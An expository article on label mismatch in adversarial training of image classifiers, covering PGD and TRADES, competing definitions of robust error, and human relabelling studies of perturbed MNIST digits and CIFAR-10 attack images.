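# Label mismatch in adversarial training: when a perturbed input keeps a label that no longer fits

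## How perturbed training examples get their labels

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models to resist small, deliberately misleading changes in their inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each example to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered version. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Each altered image needs a label, and the usual procedure reuses the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, described this reuse as common practice and argued that it puts wrong labels into the training data. Whether they are right depends on how much the alteration changes what the image shows and on what counts as the right label for an altered image, which researchers have defined in more than one way.

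A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Given a picture of a cat, it might return 0.85 for cat, 0.10 for dog and 0.05 for everything else. It predicts the class with the highest probability. Training compares these probabilities with a label y to compute a number called the loss. A hard label (also called one-hot) gives one class probability 1 and all others 0. A soft label spreads the probability across classes, such as 0.8 on cat and 0.2 on dog. For a hard label, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the labelled class. If the label is cat, a predicted probability of 0.85 for cat gives a loss of about 0.16, and 0.10 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ in small steps that lower the average loss.

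### Making the perturbed example

An attack uses the same loss but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), does this in a single step. It uses the gradient of the loss to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. The effects of these small changes add up across the thousands of pixel values in an image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

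The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attack may make. Researchers usually measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, so ε limits how far any single pixel value may move. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that a pixel value between 0 and 255 may move up or down by up to 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the core of their training method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

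1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, using the original label y.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has gone beyond the budget back to its limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven steps could carry a pixel 14 units from where it began, so the projection does real work. The whole procedure aims at one objective:

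min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for a point x + δ where the model gives the label y little probability. The outer minimum is the training, which raises the probability of y at that same point. The input changes from x to x + δ, but y stays the same, and the formula includes no check that y still describes x + δ.

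Researchers also use the original labels to score the finished model on perturbed test images. Standard accuracy is the model's accuracy on unperturbed test images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on adversarially perturbed ones. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Later studies commonly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. If some perturbed test images no longer show what their labels name, part of the measured error comes from the labels.

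### Why nobody changed the label

The original argument for keeping a perturbed input's label was based on sensor precision. Many digital images store 8 bits per pixel value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not give different answers to two inputs that a camera could not tell apart, and that for problems with well-separated classes the two should share a class. This argument is strong for a very small perturbation budget, but their own MNIST experiments used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than sixty times the precision of an 8-bit image. They justified this larger budget in a footnote, noting that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink and that people read the perturbed digits without difficulty.

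"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares adversarial training to active learning, in which a person labels new points that the model selects. In adversarial training, "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the person.

Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture similarity as people see it, using the ℓ∞ limit as a workable stand-in while calling for better measures. A budget of 8 levels is well above the smallest change an 8-bit file can register, so the sensor argument no longer covers it. Their paper also shows that the stand-in fails at some budgets. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and they used this to dismiss an earlier robustness claim at ε = 0.7. When they limited the total size of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change per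 pixel, their MNIST model kept significant resistance even at a budget of 4.5, where they remarked that the changes were large enough to confuse a human. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret at that budget. The assumption that the copied label still fits therefore always depended on the size of the budget and on the data, and these two papers supported it by inspection and plausibility. Neither reports asking people to label the training images again.

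### TRADES copies a soft label

A widely used alternative changes what gets copied. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES. With f(x) for the model's probabilities on x, it minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within the budget of L(f(x), f(x′))

The hard label appears only in the first term, which concerns the clean image. The second term keeps the model's prediction on the perturbed image x′ close to its prediction on the clean image, f(x). If the model gives a clean image 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, those probabilities are also the target for the perturbed image. The attack therefore looks for the x′ whose prediction differs most from f(x). It has to start slightly away from x, because at x the difference is zero and the gradient vanishes.

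This rule is less strict than copying y. When the model is uncertain about an image, the target for the perturbed version reflects that uncertainty, whereas a hard label assigns full probability to one class. Zhang and colleagues noted that the second term can also be applied to unlabelled images because it does not use y. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) develops such a variant, in which a model trained beforehand with standard training provides the target for each perturbed unlabelled image.

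However, TRADES still takes its soft target from x. It does not estimate what x′ shows, so it penalises the model for changing its answer even where the right answer has changed. On an easy image, the target also soon hardens, because the first term keeps pushing f(x) towards the hard label. On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy and 84.92% standard accuracy, compared with 47.04% and 87.30% for the model of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of attack. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a softer label, because TRADES also adds a term for clean images, attacks a different quantity and has a weight to tune.

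### Two kinds of mismatch

The label distribution of an input, written P(Y|x), is the probability of each class given x. Label mismatch is the difference between the true label distribution of a perturbed input and the distribution of the label assigned to it. Its standard measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

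It is 0 when the distributions agree on every class and 1 when they share none.

In the more obvious kind of mismatch, the perturbation changes the most likely class. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and an image has the hard label cat, written (1, 0, 0). If the perturbation alters the muzzle so that the true distribution becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the most likely class is now dog, but the copied label is still cat. The distance between the copied label and the true distribution is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.7.

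The probabilities can also shift while the most likely class stays the same. In an example from Dong and colleagues, worked out here for ten classes, the original belongs to its class with certainty. After the perturbation, that class has probability 0.9 and the other nine share the remaining 0.1 equally, so the distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.1 + 9 × 0.0111), or 0.1. A person who had to name one class would still agree with the copied label. Dong and colleagues nevertheless count this as label noise, which is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. They reason that if someone drew a label for each of many similar images from its true distribution, about one in ten would name another class, whereas copying gives every image the same label. This is a legitimate statistical sense of "noisy", but a weaker one than most readers will expect,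 because the copied label is wrong only about the degree of certainty.

The distance does not always distinguish a change in the most likely class from a shift in probabilities that leaves that class the same. With a hard label, the distance is 1 minus the true probability of the labelled class. It exceeds 0.5 whenever another class becomes the most likely, but it can also exceed 0.5 when the labelled class remains the most likely. For example, if the labelled class has probability 0.19 and nine others have 0.09 each, the distance is 0.81.

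Some of the mismatch may also exist before the attack. Suppose the true distribution for a clean image is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog, and the perturbation changes it to 0.6 and 0.4. The hard label cat is now 0.4 away from the true distribution, but it was already 0.2 away for the clean image. Dong and colleagues exclude this earlier mismatch by comparing the clean image's true distribution, P(Y|x), with the true distribution at x′, which gives a difference of 0.2. A TRADES target of 0.8 and 0.2 would also be off by 0.2.

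There is reason to expect more label mismatch from an attack than from random noise of the same size. If a model's probabilities equal the true ones, raising the loss against the label y lowers the true probability of y, so the attack searches for the point within the budget where the copied label fits worst. With a poor model, the attack can exploit errors that have little to do with what the image shows, leaving the true label distribution almost unchanged. If this argument holds, mismatch should get worse as the model used to generate the attack improves.

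### What the true label of a perturbed image could be

All of these sums put a true distribution at x′, and there are two candidates for what that means.

One way to label a perturbed input is to ask people. The oracle label of an input is the label an ideal judge would give it. In practice the judge is a group of people, and the spread of their answers gives a distribution over labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses this sort of judge to define a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, which for images is the human visual system, assigns the same class before and after. People can judge any image that can be shown on a screen, but their answers depend on how they are asked. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) mention work with images made to mislead people who have little time to decide, and observe that "I do not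 know" would be a plausible answer to such images.

The other candidate is the conditional probability P(Y|x), the share of each class among inputs identical to x in the population the data come from. It equals the joint probability of x and y divided by the probability of x. If x never occurs in that population, this is zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine its value.

Perturbed images may well have probability zero under the data distribution. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) studies this using the idea of a manifold, the thin region of the space of all possible images that natural ones occupy. In EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, certain background pixels never vary, so a perturbation that changes them produces an image of probability zero. On synthetic letters, where the manifold was known by construction, the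 nearest point on it to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original test image, which means the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle.

That finding means that the data do not fix a value for P(Y|x′). It also suggests a natural way to supply one, which is to give x′ the label of the nearest real image. By that rule, the copied label would usually be correct. But the rule is a convention, and the measurements come from small images of characters, which have plenty of blank background. Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, where they had to guard against real changes of class. Their definition admits such an example only if the original class remains the most probable one, though the class probabilities may shift.

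*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which the data cannot determine the label of a perturbed input. Inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label is either the first bit or the second. The two bits are always equal in the data, so both rules fit every example. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two rules give different labels. Such inputs never occur naturally, so no amount of data can determine which label is right, and any learner's expected error on them is at least one half.

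Defining a true label distribution at a perturbed input x′ therefore requires something beyond the data. Dong and colleagues posit an ideal classifier that returns the true label distribution for any input, and they assume that its output varies smoothly. Their claim about noisy labels depends on that assumption. Studies that show perturbed images to people don't need it, but they measure human judgement under particular conditions.

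### Scoring against the old label or the correct one

Definitions of robustness have the same ambiguity. An attack succeeds when the prediction on x′ differs from some reference, and Diochnos and colleagues found three different references in use in the literature.

| Name | The prediction on x′ counts as an error if it differs from | Information needed | Score of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
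| Prediction change | the model's own prediction on x | the model alone | can be bad |
| Corrupted instance | the correct label of x | labels of the originals | can be bad |
| Error region | the correct label of x′ | correct labels throughout the budget | always perfect |

The robustness term of TRADES follows the prediction-change definition, and ordinary adversarial training follows the corrupted-instance definition. All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original inputs and every perturbation within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. They think it is reasonable for images that look alike to people, but do not expect it to hold in general.

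Scoring predictions against the original labels can give absurd results when a perturbation changes the correct label. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, whose label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label. If the perturbation budget is at least one bit, the true function therefore has a risk of 1, the worst possible, under the corrupted-instance definition, which uses the original labels and which they call "constant in the ball". Its risk is 0 under the error-region definition, or "exact in the ball", which uses the correct labels of the perturbed inputs.

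Zhang and colleagues used a similar case to show that robustness and accuracy conflict. Their inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. The perfect classifier has a standard error of 0 and a robust error of 1, while a rule that always answers "positive" has an error of one half on both and so counts as more robust. Scoring both against the correct label at the perturbed point reverses the ranking. The perfect classifier then has risk 0, and the constant rule has risk 1 because an attacker can always reach a negative stripe. The conflict in this example therefore comes entirely from keeping the original label after the input is perturbed. Whether photographs of cats and dogs lie nearly this close together is a separate empirical question.

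Keeping the old label can also make a model look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on rules that answer 1 only if every bit on a list is 1, and measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must flip. Suppose the learned rule lists twenty bits and the correct one only two. By the prediction-change definition, the learned rule withstands about ten flips. By the error-region definition, it withstands at most three, because a few flips change the correct answer to 1 while the learned rule still answers 0. Training that rewards constant predictions around each example would not reveal this fault. Researchers have since looked for it in handwritten digits.

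Both groups preferred the error-region definition, and a later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), kept it. Most practical work did not use it because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains, perturbed points usually have no labels, so nobody can measure error-region risk. Theorists have no universally agreed definition, according to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) still scores each perturbed point against the label of the original.

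Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, extended the dispute to training with whole label distributions. They pointed out that the true distribution P(Y|x) is generally not the best solution under the usual objective, because that objective rewards a model for giving every perturbed input x′ the distribution of the original input x. In a one-dimensional toy problem with 60,000 samples, a small network trained this way learned a curve smoother than the true one. Their alternative compares the model's output at x′ with P(Y|x′), which makes the true distribution optimal. But it requires knowing how P(Y|x) changes from point to point, and nobody knows this for real images.

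Pang and colleagues bounded the error that copying labels can introduce. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as total variation, a model's error against the original input's label distribution differs from its error against the perturbed input's correct distribution by at most a constant C. C is the average, over the data, of the largest change in the true label distribution anywhere within the perturbation budget. It does not depend on the model, and the average mismatch at the points an attack selects cannot exceed it. Copying labels is nearly harmless for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 if C is close to zero there, but if C is large, the usual objective trains the model towards the wrong target. They expected C to be larger for more complex datasets but could not compute it outside toy problems.

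## Handwritten digits that people relabel after a permitted change

One way to test copied labels is to look for images that have changed class within the perturbation budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within budgets that some classifiers had been built to withstand, then asked people what the results showed. At a budget of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, people relabeled 88% of the digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand.

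### Two opposite errors

The idea goes back to *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). The team built a network that can run backwards, from output to image. Only part of its output determines the predicted class. They combined that part from one image with the rest of the output from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

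Those changes had no size limit. Tramèr and colleagues added one because the attack is trivial without it. An attacker who wanted to change an 8 while keeping the model's answer could submit any other digit that the model mistakes for an 8. In their definitions, O(x) is the oracle label of x, or ⊥ if x cannot be labelled. Let f be a classifier, x an input that f classifies correctly, and x* a point within distance ε of x.

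- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition presumes that the oracle label has stayed the same.
- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a real class instead of ⊥.

Ordinary adversarial examples are sensitivity-based. In an invariance-based example, the label copied from the original image is wrong, but the model still predicts it, so the usual measure of robust accuracy counts the mistake as a correct prediction.

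### The smallest change that alters the class

Whether such points exist within the budget depends on how close x is to another class. Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

where y is the label of x. If the budget ε is smaller than ε*(x), no permitted perturbation can turn x into another class. If ε is larger, at least one permitted point belongs to another class, and the training objective still asks for y there. A model that meets the objective perfectly must get that point wrong.

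A small budget avoids this, but a model trained only on changes smaller than ε*(x) may be fooled by larger ones that leave the class intact, such as faint noise spread over the whole picture. The value of ε*(x) also differs from image to image. In an earlier version of the digit study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A single budget for a whole dataset will therefore be too large for some images and too small for others.

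A better measure of distance would remove the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class lie closer to x than any input of a different class. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance and one labelled example from each class, a classifier can give any new input the label of the nearest example. That label is always right, because the example from the correct class is closer than all the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance that is 0 when two inputs get the same class and 1 when they do not.

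This lemma rules out an easy fix, but copying labels requires much less than alignment. Pixel distances are far from aligned, since a digit shifted sideways can be further from the original than a different digit is. Copying a label only requires that no image within ε of the original has changed class, and a misaligned distance can meet that requirement if ε is small enough. The lemma doesn't show whether the values of ε used in practice are small enough, so that has to be tested by experiment.

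### Building the digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for class-changing perturbations without using any model. They used two measures of size, the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes.

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect the training digits with any other label.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize each of these within set limits (up to 20 degrees of rotation, for example), since such changes should not alter what digit it is.
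3. Pick the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3 that lies almost on top of it.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range and group them into clusters.
5. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8. Erasing the left side of its loops may be enough to make a 3, in which case the other differences are unnecessary.
6. Score the candidates with a generative model, which estimates how likely each image is as a member of a given class, and keep a good one.

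The last steps halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful digits differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

The ℓ∞ version is cruder. It picks a suitable target for the digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.4, a blank pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a fully inked one can fall from 1 to 0.6, so a stroke erased as far as possible is still brighter than a newly drawn one. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

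### What people answered

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An altered digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a label other than the original.

| Permitted change | Made by | Share relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
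| ℓ∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The participants were reliable on unmodified digits. All of them gave the same answer for 98 of 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The altered digits received fewer answers, only about five each if participants saw each one equally often. That is enough to detect a clear change of class but too few to estimate a label distribution.

The published counts also disagree slightly. For the ℓ0 digits, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 relabelled, 34 unchanged and 18 without consensus, which adds up to 107 for 100 digits. The 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues reports 48, 34 and 18. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, it gives 14 relabelled digits in the text but 21% in the table. The higher figures probably include digits where the most common answer changed without reaching 70%, because both papers later use the most common answer to choose which digits to test models on. If so,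 the automated rates under the 70% rule would be 48% and 14%, which would not change the conclusion.

The digits altered by hand at a budget of 0.4 also give a rough value for Pang and colleagues' constant C, the average largest change in the label distribution within the budget. People agreed almost unanimously on the original digits, but on 88% of the altered ones at least 70% of answers moved to a new class. If we treat these answers as the true label distribution, it shifted by a total variation distance of about 0.7 or more on those digits, so C is at least about 0.6 for MNIST at this budget. The estimate rests on 50 digits and one editor.

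### Robust models keep the old label

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's prediction on a given input. Another research group had published an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 of their automatically altered digits at that budget. Its predictions matched the original labels on 96% of the digits but people's labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-altered digits, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

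These figures almost exactly match the percentages of digits that people did not relabel (100 − 37 = 63 and 100 − 88 = 12). The model kept the original answer for nearly all the digits, as certified. The proof is valid, but it concerns agreement with the copied label, which was no longer correct for many digits inside the budget.

Other robust models behaved similarly. An adversarially trained network with 92% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 agreed with people on none of the 21 digits they had relabelled at that budget, while an undefended network agreed on seven (33%). This comparison is weaker than it looks because the sample is small and the undefended network in the 2019 version also scored 0%. The size of the gap seems to depend on which undefended network is the baseline.

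In a better-controlled experiment, Tramèr and colleagues varied only the training budget. They trained networks of one design against ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the relabelled digits. The networks agreed with people less often as the training budget rose. The same happened in a second series, trained against ℓ1 perturbations (which limit the total change summed over pixels) and tested on the ℓ0 digits. Training also reduced agreement on digits altered by more than the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

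Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. At these budgets a stroke can lose at most a tenth of its brightness, so hardly any training digit can have changed class. Wrong labels during training therefore can't be the only reason that robust models ignore real changes. Training a network to give the same answer for all inputs near an example seems to cause some of this insensitivity, even when every copied label is right.

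### How a model can learn the wrong rule and score well

Training on MNIST succeeds even with larger budgets, and the certified model shows that the result generalises to new digits. This is surprising if larger budgets put contradictory labels into the training data, since one would expect such labels to make training fail. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the success to how tidy the dataset is. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an unlimited supply of them might never include the altered digits. The training set contains too few examples near the true class boundary to expose the mistake.

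They illustrate this with an artificial task. The true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is +½ or −½. Another feature, x₂, is +1 or −1. In general, x₂ is almost unrelated to the class, but in the cleaned-up dataset it nearly always has the same sign as x₁. A perturbation of up to 0.99 per feature can reverse the sign of x₁ but not that of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ then has almost perfect robust accuracy against the original labels, but an attacker can make it disagree with the oracle on every input. They suggest the number of pixels brighter than ½ as a real counterpart to x₂. This count should be nearly unrelated to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well and is robust to perturbations of 0.4.

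As in the two-bit example of Gourdeau and colleagues, two rules fit the clean data about equally well. Whenever a perturbation reverses x₁, training on the copied label pushes the model to follow x₂, so training with a large perturbation budget favours the wrong rule.

The explanation suggests fixing the problem by adding training examples that make the misleading feature useless. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker that slightly rotates and shifts each digit, then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the perturbation budget grew, as expected if training now rewards answers that people consider wrong. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but at large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

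Another option is to train on class-changing digits with corrected labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, made 500 such digits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. They started with a network adversarially trained at 0.3, which had 88.9% ordinary robust accuracy and agreed with people on 57.9% of a separate set of hand-made examples. Further training on the 500 digits with human labels raised agreement to 67.0% but reduced robust accuracy to 52.1%. Using the algorithm's labels instead reduced agreement to 28.0% and robust accuracy to 17.4%. Rauter and colleagues describe the algorithm's label as that of "the starting input", which could mean the original digit or the digit it was turned into, so the experiment may not test copied labels. Mixing the human-labelled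 digits with ordinary adversarial examples from the start of training gave 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement on the hand-made set. A network trained only on clean digits had 80.0% agreement on that set but no robust accuracy.

### From altered digits to training examples

The relabelling rates measure how often someone trying to change a digit's class can do so within the budget, not how many labels become wrong during adversarial training. The attack used in training is designed to raise the model's loss, whether or not the digit ends up looking like a different one. Tramèr and colleagues did not ask people to label the perturbed digits that their networks trained on. At 0.3, a common training budget for MNIST, even deliberate editing by hand changed the class of only about a quarter of the digits, so an attack with a different aim probably changes fewer.

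The MNIST budgets are also large. The smaller one is roughly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but replied that it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to sizeable perturbations. They also said the same conflict would appear elsewhere once models became robust enough. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the problem on photographs was still a prediction at that point.

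In one of their illustrations for photographs, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size as that change was almost invisible. This is possible in any dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes little total change. They also pointed to defences designed for a budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, at which other researchers had shown that perturbations can turn one class into another. In another study they cited, CIFAR-10 images altered by 25/255 misled human labellers.

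Later work on ImageNet confirmed that a model's prediction can stay the same when the subject of an image changes completely. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved a picture of a goose step by step towards a picture of a terrier, choosing at each step a direction that left the model's confidence unchanged. The final image looked like the terrier, but the model still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. The changes were far larger than any perturbation budget used in training. The method also worked on standard networks, which had never been trained on copied labels, so the result is poor evidence about the effect of those labels.

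More relevant evidence comes from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), in which Addepalli, Jain and colleagues show that a loss-raising attack can itself change the class. After an attack at 16/255, a CIFAR-10 frog looks partly like a deer, but its training label remains frog. They blame this conflict for the loss of standard accuracy when existing methods train at that budget. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit patterns that people ignore, whereas attacks on a robust network have to alter features that people also use. In their examples, low-contrast pictures change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. They support these claims with example pictures but don't report how many people saw a different class.

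*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports such a count for ImageNet photographs. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. When the perturbations came from a standard network, people almost always named the original animal. When they came from an adversarially trained network and had an ℓ2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original. People could not answer that a picture was unrecognisable, so some of these answers could be guesses. But when the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Many of the pictures had therefore come to resemble another class.

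This partly supports the expectation that attacks on better models cause more label mismatch, but attacks on networks trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 10 both disrupted people's answers less than attacks on the network trained at 3. That last network also never trained on perturbations as large as those shown to people, which were ten times its training budget. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues assumed that the original label still holds, because the perturbed images look the same as the clean ones.

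## CIFAR-10 attack images that people cannot label correctly

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether CIFAR-10 images keep their class at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack on the test set and labelled the images that fooled their best model. By their count, 727 of the 10,000 test images no longer matched their original labels after the attack.

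### Labelling the model's failures

The model was a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, with 366 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million images, mostly made by generative models. Its standard accuracy was 93.68%, and its robust accuracy of 73.71% was a record at the time. It misclassified 2,629 images under attack, including 632 that it also got wrong without an attack.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, assigned each of the 2,629 attacked images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The published totals imply that the three people correctly labelled an average of about 1,675 attacked images (64%). GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160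 (44%).

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images (about 284) deceptive, because the model predicted the same wrong class that most raters chose. The label distribution of a deceptive image therefore has a new most likely class. In the published examples, the attack added features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. The other invalid images are ambiguous. They show no clear object, and their label distributions are spread over several classes.

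The rule can miss a large label mismatch. Suppose an image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each rater picks one of the two at random. There is a 69% chance that at least two of the four raters will pick the original class, which would make the image valid even though its hard label is 0.5 away from the true distribution.

The rule can also count an image as made invalid by the attack when it was already unclear before the attack, because the rule doesn't use people's answers on the clean versions. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the clean versions correctly and failed to label about 300 correctly. Some of the 727 invalid images may be attacked versions of those 300.

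### The estimated human ceiling

To estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. Adding the 1,675 correct answers gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%.

The paper attributes the missing 10% or so to images that no longer fit their labels, but it counts 7.27% of the test set as invalid. Mistakes that people make even on clean images account for much of the difference. The average person made about 954 mistakes on the attacked images and would have made about 300 without the attack, so the attack caused about 650, or about 6.6% of the test set.

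The assumption about the other 7,371 images is generous, since people make some mistakes even on clean CIFAR-10 images. An error rate of 2% on those images would lower the ceiling to about 89%. People may also see a new class in some of them while the model keeps its original answer, as happened with the relabelled MNIST digits. The raters never saw these images, so the study could not detect such changes, and 727 could be an undercount.

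The ceiling also depends on which network the attack targeted. AutoAttack altered these images to mislead one particular network, and attacking a different one would produce different images and possibly a different number of invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures do not show how people would perform against an attack designed to mislead people.

Three raters are very few, and all three worked on the project. They knew that every image came from an attack, and the labelling page showed them a running score and how often they agreed with the network. They had a reason to find invalid images, which could have lowered their accuracy, but they could also have learned to distrust the most obvious answer, which would have raised it. They always saw the attacked version of an image first, so they had the advantage of a second look when they labelled the clean version.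 Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged the small number of raters and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

Independent evidence at this budget is scarce. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most of the audience, like the model, labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. The perturbations stayed within 8/255, but the evidence is anecdotal because there were only two images and a short list of possible answers. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a larger survey, in which 330 people judged only whether an image had been perturbed. People can notice a perturbation and still recognise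 the object, so the survey does not measure label mismatch.

### What invalid images do to the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated the scores without the 727 invalid images, which leaves 9,273.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7,371 correct (73.71%) | 7,371 correct (79.49%) |
| Model, with the average person labelling its failures | 9,046 correct (90.46%) | about 8,945 correct (96.46%) |

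The model's score could only rise, because every image removed was one of its errors. Nobody checked for invalid images among the 7,371 that it got right. If 200 of those were invalid, removing them too would give a score of 79.04%, so the omission probably matters little.

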